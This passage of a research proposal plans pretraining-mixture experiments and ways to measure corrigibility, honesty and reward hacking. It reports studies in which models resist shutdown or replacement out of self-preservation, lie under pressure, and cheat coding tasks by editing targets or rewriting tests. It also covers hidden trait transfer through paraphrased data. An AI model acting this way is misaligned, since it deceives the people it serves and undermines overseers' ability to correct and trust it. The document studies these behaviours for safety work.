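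Scores on the tests that the study groups as social reasoning tended to rise with the share of code. The correlations were between 0.24 and 0.51, which could easily be chance with so few mixtures. Still, the results show no sign that a moderate amount of code damages a model's understanding of people, which the model needs to follow a question about oversight or deception. The study doesn't cover mixtures that are mostly code, and it warns that results from small models may not hold for larger ones.

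*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested much higher shares of code, but in fine-tuning. Across 14 base models, fine-tuning on code alone or on an equal mixture of code and prose gave the best results on 64% of natural-language tasks and 86% of tasks in maths and code understanding. Those models had already learned language in pretraining, so the finding is weak evidence about a model pretrained almost entirely on code.

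Changes in the data also affect some abilities more than others. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) held 70% of the pretraining data fixed and varied the tasks that made up the rest. Performance on only 14 of the 27 tasks changed detectably with the amount of practice. A code sweep could therefore leave a model able to understand some safety questions but not others, so the laboratory would have to check each type separately.

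### Procedural data

Several groups have found that a model learns language faster if it first learns to predict the patterns in procedural data. All of these experiments used this data before ordinary pretraining, and none of them shows that procedural data can replace language.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. At every step, a tiny neural network computes each cell's next state from the cell itself and its eight neighbours. The network's parameters are random and stay fixed, so it applies an arbitrary rule. Each sequence in the data uses a new rule, and a program cuts the successive grids into blocks of four cells and turns each block into a token. A model can't have memorized the rule, so it has to infer the rule from the earlier grids to predict the next token well.

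The researchers kept only sequences that a standard compression program couldn't shrink by more than half, which excludes patterns that quickly become repetitive. They trained models on 164 million tokens of this data and then on ordinary text, code or maths. Between the two stages, they reset the parameters that represent individual tokens, since a block of cells has no meaning in English. In the main tests, perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 4 to 6% lower than without the warm-up. The models also reached a given level of performance 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. The gains on reasoning tests were modest. For example, when models had 32 attempts at each problem in a set of school maths questions, the success rate rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

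*Procedural Pretraining* used simpler programs that sort a sequence, remove repeated symbols or produce balanced brackets. Training small models on bracket sequences raised their accuracy at finding an item in a long list from about 10% to 98%. Shuffling the procedural sequences removed the benefit, so the benefit depended on the order of the symbols. In larger experiments, models that first read a few million procedural tokens needed 55% as much web text, 67% as much code or 86% as much maths to match ordinary models.

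Procedural data replaced only a small part of the missing 45% of web text. The ordinary model was trained on about 655 million tokens of web text. The other was trained on 2.1 million procedural tokens and then about 360 million tokens of web text, so web text still made up more than 99% of its data. The result shows that procedural data can reduce the amount of human text a model needs, but not what happens when procedural data makes up half of the mixture. In some of Lee's experiments, the benefit peaked at an intermediate amount of procedural data.

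The benefit is smaller in larger models but still present. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to seven billion parameters, some on as many as 100 billion tokens. A warm-up on interleaved brackets raised average scores on ten benchmarks by 1.3 points in models with three billion parameters and by 0.6 points in the seven-billion-parameter model.

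Earlier researchers had suggested that brackets teach a model something like grammar. Yamaguchi's team found no consistent improvement on grammar tests, but the models became better at retrieving information from earlier in a text. This would explain why cellular automata also worked, since predicting a cell requires looking back at the previous grid. In the team's experiments, a warm-up on removing repeated symbols lowered scores by 7.2 points, although it was one of the most useful tasks in *Procedural Pretraining*. The two studies differ in model size and much else, so the reason for the conflict is uncertain, but the effects of procedural data clearly vary.

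The benefit of the warm-up also seems to depend on the text that follows it. When Yamaguchi and colleagues followed it with 82% code, 18% maths and no web text, the gain fell from 1.9 points to 0.2. The benchmarks test reading and common sense in English, so a model that had seen so little prose may have been too weak to show any improvement.

Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) reported less encouraging results in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*. They trained small models on artificial grammars, cellular automata, piano music, protein sequences or random numbers, and then on English, Dutch and Chinese. The best-performing models needed only about 60% of the usual number of tokens to reach the same prediction error. But scores on language tests did not reliably improve, and extra English text helped far more than any alternative.

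Lee and colleagues had found the opposite, that 164 million tokens of cellular automata were a better warm-up than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. The results probably differ because of how much text the models read afterwards. Lee's models went on to read billions of tokens, so a little more text at the start made hardly any difference, whereas Veitsman's had only a small language collection, so every extra page helped. A sweep with a human share of 1 or 5% would be closer to Veitsman's setup, where nothing else was a good substitute for text.

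Some of this data also contains human influence that isn't obvious. Veitsman and colleagues took the rules of their artificial grammars from a collection of parsed English sentences, and people composed the piano music. Even random numbers slightly lowered prediction error, so part of the benefit may not come from structure. For a sweep that aims to remove human influence, cellular automata with random rules are a better choice than grammars modelled on English.

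Lee and colleagues hope eventually to do all pretraining on clean synthetic data and then teach the model language from a small, carefully chosen collection of human text, partly because ordinary text contains human biases. They leave open whether cellular automata can replace language on that scale. Such a model would sit near the bottom of the sweep, with a human share of a few per cent at most.

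## How would the runs be set up?

The shares of a mixture add up to 100%, so a laboratory can't lower the share of human text without raising the share of something else. *What is a mixture design?*, from the US standards institute NIST, illustrates this with stainless steel, where less iron means more copper, nickel or chromium.

The result can depend heavily on what replaces the human text. In *Theory and performance of substitution models for estimating relative causal effects*, Tomova, Gilthorpe and Tennant (2022) simulated diets in which they had set the effect of every nutrient on blood sugar. Eating 100 calories of meat instead of fish raised blood sugar by 0.16 milligrams per decilitre, but eating the same meat instead of a mix of cereal, dairy, fish, nuts and other foods lowered it by 0.65. Human text, like meat in this simulation, may have no single effect. Each run should therefore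 use only one kind of replacement data, and the results for each kind need their own curve. Machine paraphrases, code and the output of cellular automata would be three reasonable choices.

### Substitution and addition

*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) varied the share of code in two ways, using models with 374 million parameters. In a substitution sweep, the total stayed at 132 billion tokens while code rose from 0 to 90% of it. In an *addition sweep*, every model was trained on 132 billion tokens of ordinary language plus increasing amounts of code, up to half of the data. If an addition sweep holds the amount of human text fixed, the total is that amount divided by the human share, so it grows quickly as the share falls.

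The table gives the token counts, in billions, for a small experiment that starts from 20 billion tokens of human text.

| Human share | Substitution: human + replacement | Total | Addition: human + replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 + 0 | 20 | 20 + 0 | 20 |
| 60% | 12 + 8 | 20 | 20 + 13.3 | 33.3 |
| 30% | 6 + 14 | 20 | 20 + 46.7 | 66.7 |
| 10% | 2 + 18 | 20 | 20 + 180 | 200 |

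The substitution sweep reduces both the amount of human text a model is trained on and that text's share of the data. The addition sweep reduces only the share, because it dilutes the human text without removing any. Suppose that at a human share of 30%, honesty drops by ten points in the substitution sweep. If it drops just as far at the same share in the addition sweep, dilution is enough to explain the change. If it doesn't drop at all there, the loss of 14 billion tokens of human text probably caused the drop in the substitution sweep.

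The addition sweep has its own weakness because its models also train for longer. Petty and colleagues dealt with this by training extra models on language alone, matching each mixture's total number of tokens. Here, that would mean comparing the 30% model with one trained on 66.7 billion tokens of human text.

A laboratory can also remove human text without replacing it. Minder and colleagues did this with harmful documents by leaving them in the data but ignoring the model's predictions on them when adjusting the parameters. The filtered model therefore went through the same batches as the unfiltered one without learning to predict the harmful text. Doing this to 14 billion of the 20 billion human tokens would produce a model that had lost as much human text as the 30% model but had gained no code, so any difference between the two would come from the code.

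An analysis that pools both sweeps should include the amounts of human text and replacement data separately, rather than the human share alone. In simulations, *A comparison of methods for analysing compositional data* (Tomova, Walmsley and colleagues, 2025) found that analysing proportions is equivalent to analysing amounts when the total is fixed, but can give radically different estimates when the total varies.

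### The same documents in two wordings

The sharpest test of authorship uses the same documents in their original human wording and in a machine paraphrase.

The laboratory would have a language model paraphrase every document in the human collection, then give each document a random number between 0 and 100. In the run with a 30% human share, the model being trained would get the original of every document numbered below 30 and the paraphrase of all the others. Every run would cover the same topics and nearly the same facts. A document that appears in its original wording in the 10% run would also do so in the 30% run, which removes some of the chance variation between runs.

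*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) used pairs like this on a small scale to compare how long people would take to read human and machine text. Each of its 496 pairs consists of a news article and a machine rewrite. The model was instructed to cover the same facts and attributed statements, add nothing from outside and leave out nothing substantial. For pretraining, a second model would have to check millions of paraphrases. When one fails, the laboratory should discard the original as well, or the human version of the collection will contain difficult documents that the machine version lacks.

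Even a faithful paraphrase changes the style. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared 3,000 human passages with versions that a language model had improved, and found longer words and a less varied vocabulary in the machine versions. If models trained on human text and models trained on paraphrases differed in honesty, style could be the cause. To test this, the laboratory could make a second set of paraphrases with instructions to match the word length and variety of the originals. If models trained on the two sets of paraphrases also differed in honesty, style would be at least part of the explanation.

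A paraphrase may also carry traits of the model that wrote it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved dolphins, and had it paraphrase sentences on subjects such as microscopes. They kept only the paraphrases that a second model scored above 0.95 for faithfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on them. This copy named dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model with no such instruction. The effect was almost as large when the original sentences insulted dolphins. For other animals, the effect was 11 points for eagles but under 4 for elephants, wolves and owls.

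This may be less of a problem in pretraining. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the transfer of traits through number sequences is a side effect of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters, as pretraining does. It also depended on context. One model named wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it named wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, and in 13% when the researchers removed those instructions. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so it is hard to tell whether the same explanation applies to the dolphins.

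Using several paraphrasers is an easy precaution, because a trait can pass even to a different model when the training questions cover a wide range of subjects, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). If three unrelated models each paraphrase a third of the documents, no single model's character will dominate. A separate run for each paraphraser at one share, perhaps 10%, would show whether the choice of paraphraser matters.

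### Other things that change with the human share

Topic is a problem mainly when code replaces prose, because the subject matter also shifts from things like recipes and family arguments to things like databases. An extra run could use human prose about programming as the replacement. If that run had the same effect as the code run, the subject would matter more than the format.

Quality can differ even between paired documents, because a paraphraser repairs garbled sentences. The laboratory should select well-written originals, which need less repair. It could also train one human-only model on poorer pages. If that model were as honest and corrigible as the others, quality would be unlikely to explain the rest of the curve.

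Repetition can vary without anyone intending it. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, calculate the number of times a model reads each document from a source as

r = h × total tokens ÷ unique tokens from that source

where h is the source's share of the mixture. Suppose a laboratory has only 10 billion unique tokens of human text for a run of 20 billion. The human-only model reads everything twice, while the 30% model doesn't get through the collection once. The human-only model could then do worse simply because it had memorized more.

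Training on all the text twice in every run wouldn't completely solve this, because repetition does more harm when there is little fresh text in the mix. In more than 2,000 training runs, Sedova and colleagues found that a scarce source could be reused 15 to 20 times in a mixture, whereas earlier work on single sources had found a safe limit of about four. It is better to collect enough human text for the largest run and use no document twice.

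Text near the end of training can have an outsized influence, as Tice and colleagues found with stories about AI, so the laboratory should spread human and replacement documents evenly through each run. Many developers finish pretraining with a stage of specially selected data, and Tice and colleagues included multiple-choice questions in theirs. In this experiment, such a stage would give the 0% model human text, so any training on the test format should wait until post-training.

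Human text also contains most of what a model reads about AI. Tice and colleagues' blocklist for such material flagged 9.3% of their main pretraining data, including passages about menacing fictional machines. If a laboratory replaced 90% of that data with code, discussion of AI would fall to about 1%, and a change in corrigibility might result from that drop rather than from the smaller share of human text. The main sweep should therefore remove this material from every source, including the human-only collection. A few extra runs could then add the same amount back at several different shares of human text.

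### When the models differ in skill

A model trained mostly on code or cellular automata will probably be worse at English. Petty and colleagues warn that results from mixtures with very little natural language are hard to interpret, because the model may not understand its instructions. In their experiments, more code improved arithmetic and tasks with structured output but could harm performance on grammar and factual knowledge.

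In the simplest comparison, every model trains on the same number of tokens, even though some will end up less skilled. This shows what happens when a developer with a fixed budget changes the mixture. But if the 3% model appears less honest, that could be because it misread the questions.

Another option is to train the weaker models for longer, until they predict human text as well as the others. But training the 10% model for longer also shows it more human text, which changes the treatment, and the 0% model might never catch up. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) also points out that prediction error is an unreliable guide to what a model can do.

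Researchers could instead compare the finished 10% model with an earlier snapshot of the human-only model that has the same reading-test score. This can mislead, even if it seems fairer, because the difference in training text itself changed the models' reading skill.

*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary trial of a civics class meant to increase voting. After the class, the researchers measure the students' interest in politics and compare only those with low interest. In the group that took the class, the students who are still uninterested are the hardest to reach, and many are poor. The uninterested students in the other group include many who would have become interested if they had taken the class. The class could then seem to reduce voting even if it increased it. Of 75 political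 science experiments published in three leading journals between 2012 and 2014, almost half made this mistake by adjusting for something that the treatment could have changed, or by dropping participants because of it. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls such adjustment "almost always a bad idea".

Models can get the same reading score for different reasons. The human-only snapshot scores badly because its training stopped early, and the code model because it has read so few conversations. Dropping every run that fails a reading test would be worse than matching models by score, since it might leave only a few lucky runs at a 3% share of human text. And if human text makes models honest partly by teaching them to understand people, holding understanding constant removes part of the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

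The main result should therefore come from models trained on the same number of tokens, and the report should include their reading scores. It would also help to include models trained only on human text and stopped after 2 or 6 billion tokens, to show how safety scores change when a model is weak for a reason other than who wrote its training text. The tests will need a correction for answers that a model gives without understanding the question.

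### Doses, seeds and checks

Human shares of 0, 1, 3, 10, 30, 60 and 100% would suit most of the predictions. Each step from 1 to 30% roughly triples the amount of human text, because a small amount may produce most of the effect. Evenly spaced shares would leave a large gap between 0 and the next share, where the curve could change most. Researchers shouldn't fit a straight line by default, because the shape of the curve is unknown. In one of the dietary simulations by Tomova, Walmsley and colleagues, two relationships gave exactly the same effect for swapping one calorie but gave 0.40 and 0.28 for swapping 100.

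The same share also represents very different amounts of text at different scales. One per cent is 200 million tokens in a 20-billion-token run and 5.5 billion in a 550-billion-token run. In OLMo-3, the "evil" direction levelled off after 12 billion tokens. That amount is 60% of the smaller run but about 2% of the larger one, so the same threshold could appear at very different shares in the two runs.

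Each condition needs several runs with different random seeds. A seed is a number that determines the random parts of a run, mainly the starting parameters and the order of the documents. Testing one model on thousands of questions measures that model precisely but doesn't show whether another model trained on the same data would behave the same way.

Studies disagree about how much seeds matter. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters, and found that training was highly consistent apart from a few outlying runs. *Physics of Language Models* reports large differences in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Many of the differences remained when the data order was the same. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald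 and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models trained with different seeds drifted apart and then slowly came back together during training, while those of small models never came back together. All these results concern language skills, and dispositions could vary more.

Comparing models trained with the same seed reduces noise. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained three-billion-parameter models with three seeds. The average benchmark score without a procedural warm-up ranged from 54.0 to 54.5, while the gain from the warm-up was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On a grammar test, though, the gain still ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. Three seeds are a reasonable minimum for expensive models, and small models should have at least five, the number Petty and colleagues used.

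Post-training must be identical for every model, with the same conversations in the same order, or its effects could be mistaken for effects of pretraining. It should also be short. Tice and colleagues used about 4 billion tokens in the first stage of their post-training, which would be a fifth of what a small model reads in all of pretraining. That much data could teach the 0% model much of what it was supposed to lack. Testing the base models as well gives a measurement that post-training can't have affected.

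A positive control is a condition that should produce a difference if the tests work. The laboratory could create one by adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the human-only mixture, at about 1% of the text. Such documents had a strong effect in Tice's models. If the tests can't detect this change, a flat curve for human text would be very weak evidence that the share of human text has no effect.

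Finally, the researchers should publish their predictions, main measures and rules for excluding runs before training begins. Comparing 18 mixtures with the human-only model on three dispositions gives 54 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, two or three would look significant even if human text had no effect. Publishing predictions in advance also makes it harder to invent an explanation afterwards that fits whatever result appears. For example, someone who expects human characters to protect a model should say beforehand how far corrigibility will fall at 10% human text and 90% code.

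### What it would cost

Seven doses and three kinds of replacement data would make 21 conditions, but the condition with 100% human text is the same for all three kinds, which leaves 19. Three seeds per condition would make 57 runs. A run at the size of Tice's models takes about 20,000 chip-hours, so a substitution sweep would take about 1.14 million chip-hours, or about seven weeks on a thousand chips.

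The cost of a run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the estimate is

20,000 × (1 ÷ 6.9) × (20 ÷ 550) ≈ 105 hours

or about 6,000 hours for all 57 runs. Small runs often use chips less efficiently, so this may be optimistic. At the 192 chip-hours or less that Li and colleagues needed for each of their billion-parameter models, the sweep would take up to 11,000 hours. Neither figure includes writing the paraphrases, post-training or the tests. The positive control adds three more runs.

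The addition sweep takes about as much compute again, even if it covers only the 60% and 30% shares. Those two conditions together use five times as many tokens as one substitution run. With three kinds of replacement data and three seeds, they would take about 4,700 hours, and the human-only models with matching totals would take another 1,600. A 10% condition would need ten times the tokens of a substitution run, and a 1% condition a hundred times, so the lowest shares are practical only in the substitution sweep.

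A sensible plan would be to run the small version first and then repeat the most informative conditions with larger models. At the size of Tice's models, three conditions with three seeds each would take 180,000 hours, less than a sixth of the full sweep.

The small version can show whether the procedure works and how much results vary between seeds, and it might reveal a large effect. But it can't rule out an effect that appears only in larger models. Most of the benefit of Minder's early comments in moral dilemmas appeared only at the larger of two model sizes, and even the smaller models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. Small models are also unsuited to testing reward hacking in realistic work. Tice and colleagues say that even their 6.9-billion-parameter models lack the abilities needed for long tasks with tools, and a model that can't write working software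 has little opportunity to rig the software's tests.

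## How can the three dispositions be measured at every share?

Most tests give a score even to a model that can't read the questions, and that score can look like a change in safety.

Suppose a test describes situations and offers two actions in each, one aligned with the developers' wishes and one misaligned. A model understands a fraction c of the questions, and on those it picks the misaligned action at its true rate, m. On the rest it guesses. Then

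observed misalignment = c × m + (1 − c) × 0.5

Let m be 20% for every model in the sweep, so that human text has no effect on disposition. A model that understands every question scores 20%, one that understands half of them scores 35%, and one that understands none scores 50%. If understanding falls with the human share, misalignment will seem to more than double as human text disappears. If m were 80%, the same loss of understanding would make the models look safer.

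Published scores can have this problem too. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the ordinary base model scored 45% misalignment, close to the 50% expected from guessing. That score alone fits a model that is misaligned nearly half the time, but also one that is never misaligned, understands a tenth of the questions and guesses on the rest. Their best model's 9% helps decide between these, because it means that model guessed on at most 18% of the questions. If the ordinary model understood as many questions as the best one, its true misalignment rate was about 44%. But the best model's extra documents could have improved its understanding as well as its choices, so the ordinary model may have understood fewer.

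### Checking that a model understands

The simplest remedy is to ask a factual question about each scenario in the same format, such as which of the two actions would leave the engineers able to switch the system off. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't understand, then c is twice its accuracy on these questions, minus one. An accuracy of 75% means that it understands half of them. The true rate is then

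m = (observed − 0.5 × (1 − c)) ÷ c

For the model that scored 35%, this gives 20%, as it should. But dividing by c magnifies errors. When c is 0.1, an error of two points in the score becomes an error of 20 points in m. When c is zero, m is undefined, and the plot should have a gap. Moskvoretskii and colleagues treated their earliest snapshots this way, marking those that couldn't write coherent text as impossible to measure rather than as lacking the trait.

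The correction assumes that the questions a model understands are typical of the test, but they are probably the simplest ones, so all the questions should be short and about equally hard. It also assumes that guesses split evenly between the options, whereas a weak model may choose option A every time. Asking each question with the options in both orders solves this, because a model that always picks the first option will then pick the misaligned action half the time. The order can matter a great deal. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) gave census questions to base models and found that, with the answers in random order, the responses were spread almost evenly over the options, regardless of model size.

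A third answer option can reveal guessing without a separate check. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses easy questions with two options that reflect opposite tendencies and a third that is usually a poor choice whichever tendency a model has. A model that always guessed would pick the third option a third of the time, so a model that picks it on 10% of the questions is probably guessing on about 30%. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to 28 tendencies and 8,376 questions, each targeting a range on a seven-point scale. A second language model that judged each range without seeing the intended one matched it exactly on only 30.5% of the questions, though it came within one point at both ends on 83%. The tendencies include the need for power but not corrigibility or reward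 hacking, so a sweep would need new questions for those two.

The answer format also affects the measurement. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, distinguishes between asking a model for the letter of an answer and calculating the probability it assigns to each answer's text. Small models often can't answer by letter. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) cites one that rose above chance on a lettered general-knowledge exam only after 6 trillion tokens of training, 300 times as many as in a 20-billion-token run. Scoring the text suits base models better, but longer answers tend to be less probable, and there is no single correct way to adjust for this. One reasonable method is to compare each answer's probability after the scenario with its probability without the scenario, so that common phrases have no advantage.

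Finally, a laboratory could give every model the same short course in English and in the test format. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) explains that without such training, a model may score higher just because it has seen more tasks of that type. But the course itself can affect the results. In reasoning tests, the same base model performed quite differently after fine-tuning on different datasets. The laboratory should therefore try a second course on a few models, and neither course should mention oversight, lying or cheating.

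A language course makes a true zero impossible, even if a machine writes the course. Tice and colleagues gave all their models a billion tokens of multiple-choice practice, which would be almost 5% of the training data if added to a 20-billion-token run. The label on the plot's lowest point should therefore give the total amount of language, including the course.

Different tests also fail in different directions when a model doesn't understand them.

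| Test | Models it suits | Likely result without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two described actions | Base models and assistants | About 50% misaligned |
| A shutdown request during a task | Agents with tools | Resistance, if the model carries on working |
| Pressure to contradict a known fact | Assistants | Few lies, because the model has no belief to contradict |
| A coding task with editable tests | Models in reinforcement learning | No cheating, because nothing passes |

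One loss of skill could therefore make the same model look less corrigible and more honest.

### Corrigibility

Obeying a shutdown request is only part of corrigibility. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that Nate Soares and colleagues, who framed the problem in 2015, also wanted agents to avoid deception, preserve safety measures such as shutdown buttons, and repair them if they break. A model might stop when told to but leave a broken shutdown button unrepaired, so a test needs separate questions about each of these behaviors.

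Described scenarios suit base models because the model only has to predict what a character will do. If the character is an AI assistant, the score measures how the model predicts an assistant would behave. This is worth measuring before post-training, but it isn't yet the model's own behavior.

After post-training, a laboratory can test for self-preservation without relying on what a model claims about itself. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave models the benchmark results of two AI systems, one in use and one proposed as its replacement. The replacement was always better on average, by up to five percentage points. Each model judged the same figures twice, once as the system in use and once as the replacement. Keeping the old system both times is consistent, since a small improvement may not justify switching.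 A model shows self-preservation bias if it rejects the switch as the system in use but recommends it as the replacement. Most of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of the scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did it in 3.5%.

A model that answered at random would reverse itself in this way in 25% of the scenarios, and so appear far more attached to its survival than Claude. But it would vote against itself in both roles equally often, which Migliarini and colleagues regard as a sign of confusion. Subtracting the second rate from the first removes the effect of guessing. A model that argues for whichever side it represents, as a lawyer would, still gets a high score. Reasoning skill also affects the results. The ordinary version of one Qwen model showed the bias in 77% of the scenarios, and the version trained to reason at length showed it in 33%.

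Shutdown tests with real tasks need an agent, a model that works through many steps and uses tools such as a command line. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) took recordings of agents working on coding tasks, inserted a shutdown request partway through, and recorded what the model did next. The recording can come from a different model, so a laboratory could put every model in the sweep in the same situation, including models that would not have reached that point on their own. *ShutdownMod* counted an empty or garbled reply as no decision, and a sweep should do the same.

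In 63,000 trials, seven recent models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate for any model on one of these sets was 11.7%. With rates this low, a few hundred trials per model would not be enough to compare models trained on different shares of human text.

The models in these trials could check a digital signature to verify that the request came from their operator. In a smaller set of trials without that option, Claude Fable 5's rate on one benchmark was 23%, compared with zero in the main trials. Refusing an unverified request can be sensible, because anyone might have planted it. When the researchers hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 and Fable 5 for one. If models can't verify the request in a shutdown test, researchers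 therefore can't tell resistance from caution, or obedience from gullibility. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) examines a similar problem in ordinary conversation, namely which of twelve models accept correction without being exploitable. The tests at each share of human text should include bad corrections as well as good ones.

Even in the signed trials, some models confirmed that a request was genuine but carried on anyway. Most models that failed to comply on the benchmarks issued the next command without openly refusing, so counting refusals would miss them. Some of this looks like misunderstanding. One model, told that it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop, decided to finish quickly before the budget ran out. A weak model will make more such mistakes, so it needs a comprehension check here too, perhaps one that shows it the request and asks what the operator wants.

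Biyani's method also can't detect a model that prevents the request from arriving, so an agent that talked its operator out of asking would get a perfect score.

### Honesty

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separated lying from ignorance by establishing what a model believed before judging whether it had lied. They asked the model three times, in neutral terms, about a fact such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. For yes-or-no facts, they added two indirect questions. If the answers agreed, the researchers treated the shared answer as the model's belief. In a separate conversation, they pressured the model to say something else, for example by giving it the job of defending an organization's record. A second language model classified the position each answer took. An answer that contradicted the model's belief counted as a lie, whether or not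 the belief was true.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.87) but also to lie more (correlation with honesty −0.60). The second result comes partly from the scoring, which can't count a model as lying if it has no consistent belief. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama model in the test, had the lowest lying rate, at 13.1% of cases, compared with 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Llama was also openly honest in only 13.9% of cases, compared with Claude's 47.6%. In the rest, it avoided the question or had no consistent belief. Among answers that were either lies or openly honest, 49% of Llama's were lies, compared with 36% of Claude's.

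Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis without the cases in which a model had no belief. Larger models still lied more, although the correlation was weaker. A sweep should use this version of the analysis and report how many cases remain, because a model trained mostly on code may have stable beliefs about very few of the facts.

A better test would give every model the same information. In one of MASK's six types of question, the instructions state the relevant facts and then encourage the model to mislead the user. A simple version could tell the model that a shop's jackets leak and that the manager wants to sell them, and then have a customer ask whether they are waterproof. Asking a neutral question first would show whether the model could use the information it was given.

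MASK covers false statements, but a model can also mislead people by sounding too confident. Calibration measures how well confidence matches accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in a set of answers and 60% of them are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. If a model can only guess at yes-or-no questions but gives each answer 50% confidence, it will be right about half the time, so it is well calibrated. Calibration is therefore useful at low human shares, but it can't replace a test of lying, because a well-calibrated model could still lie to a customer about whether a jacket is waterproof.

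Calibration also doesn't show whether a model admits ignorance when it has the chance. One of the scales that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues developed measures the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge. Too much of it leads to invention and too little to useless silence, so they model the chance of a good answer as a hill:

P(good answer) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the model's position on the scale, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the question, and σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The constant a sets how steep the sides are, and A raises the peak to 1. The researchers set l and u for each question in advance, then find the θ that makes the model's answers most probable. Plotting θ against the human share in a sweep would distinguish a model that invents answers from one that refuses to give any, which a simple error rate would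 not do.

### Reward hacking

A base model has no reward to pursue, so this disposition shows mainly during reinforcement learning, or in a task that a finished model could cheat on. To measure it, researchers need a task where a model can score well without achieving the real goal, and where they can check both the score and whether the model achieved the goal.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small environment for measuring reward hacking, based on an arithmetic game. The model gets some numbers and a target, and must reach the target using each number once. For example, it can reach 26 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 7 + 5. The problem is in one file and the test that checks the answer is in another, and the model can edit both. It could therefore cheat by changing the target to 15 and submitting 3 + 5 + 7, or by rewriting the test so that every answer passes.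 Training uses a proxy reward, which is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original problem, and the model never receives it. An attempt counts as reward hacking if the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0.

The researchers trained eight models on this task with reinforcement learning, and only two learned to cheat. They then tested the effect of first fine-tuning models on another model's solutions. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test, as developers commonly do. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, passed by cheating. After fine-tuning on this set, the models that hadn't learned to cheat before still almost never did at first. But during reinforcement learning, several learned to use the loophole within 100 steps, and one ended up cheating in 96% of its attempts. Llama 3.1 8B still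 didn't learn to cheat. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning the worst affected model, its cheating stayed near zero.

So both the post-training examples and the replacement data in the sweep need to be checked for cheating. Reasoning traces and machine-written code may contain solutions that pass by cheating. If they do, a model with a low human share could hack more because it was trained on more cheating, not because it was trained on less human text. In a further experiment with 2,000 examples, raising the cheating share from 5% to 10 or 20% made hacking start sooner. Cheating scattered through billions of pretraining tokens may matter less than cheating in a small fine-tuning set, but that would need to be checked.

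Khalifa and colleagues also tested their models on ordinary programming problems. They counted cheating only among solutions that passed the visible tests, because otherwise a model that failed every test would appear never to cheat. On this measure, one model's cheating rose from 4% to 41% after both stages of training on the arithmetic game.

Dividing by passing solutions can mislead in the other direction when models differ in skill. Suppose two models each cheat successfully in 10 of 100 attempts. The better programmer also solves 40 problems properly, so cheating makes up 20% of its passing solutions. The weaker one solves none properly, so its rate is 100%. A report should therefore give the number of cheats, proper solutions and failures.

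Lack of skill can also cause cheating. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small models rewrite the tests for programming problems during reinforcement learning. Both tried this from the start but usually failed because their own code couldn't pass the new tests. They went back to solving the problems, got little reward, and then returned to cheating with tests that checked nothing. With easier problems, the more capable model kept solving them properly. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, successful cheating began sooner.

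A model trained on a low share of human text might cheat more because honest work earns it so little reward. One way to reduce this problem is to include tasks that every model can solve. Another is to use Wu and Tang's limit and set it where the weakest model can reach it, so that honest work earns every model about the same reward. Wu and Tang also measured programming skill with the tests locked, so that cheating doesn't affect the skill score.

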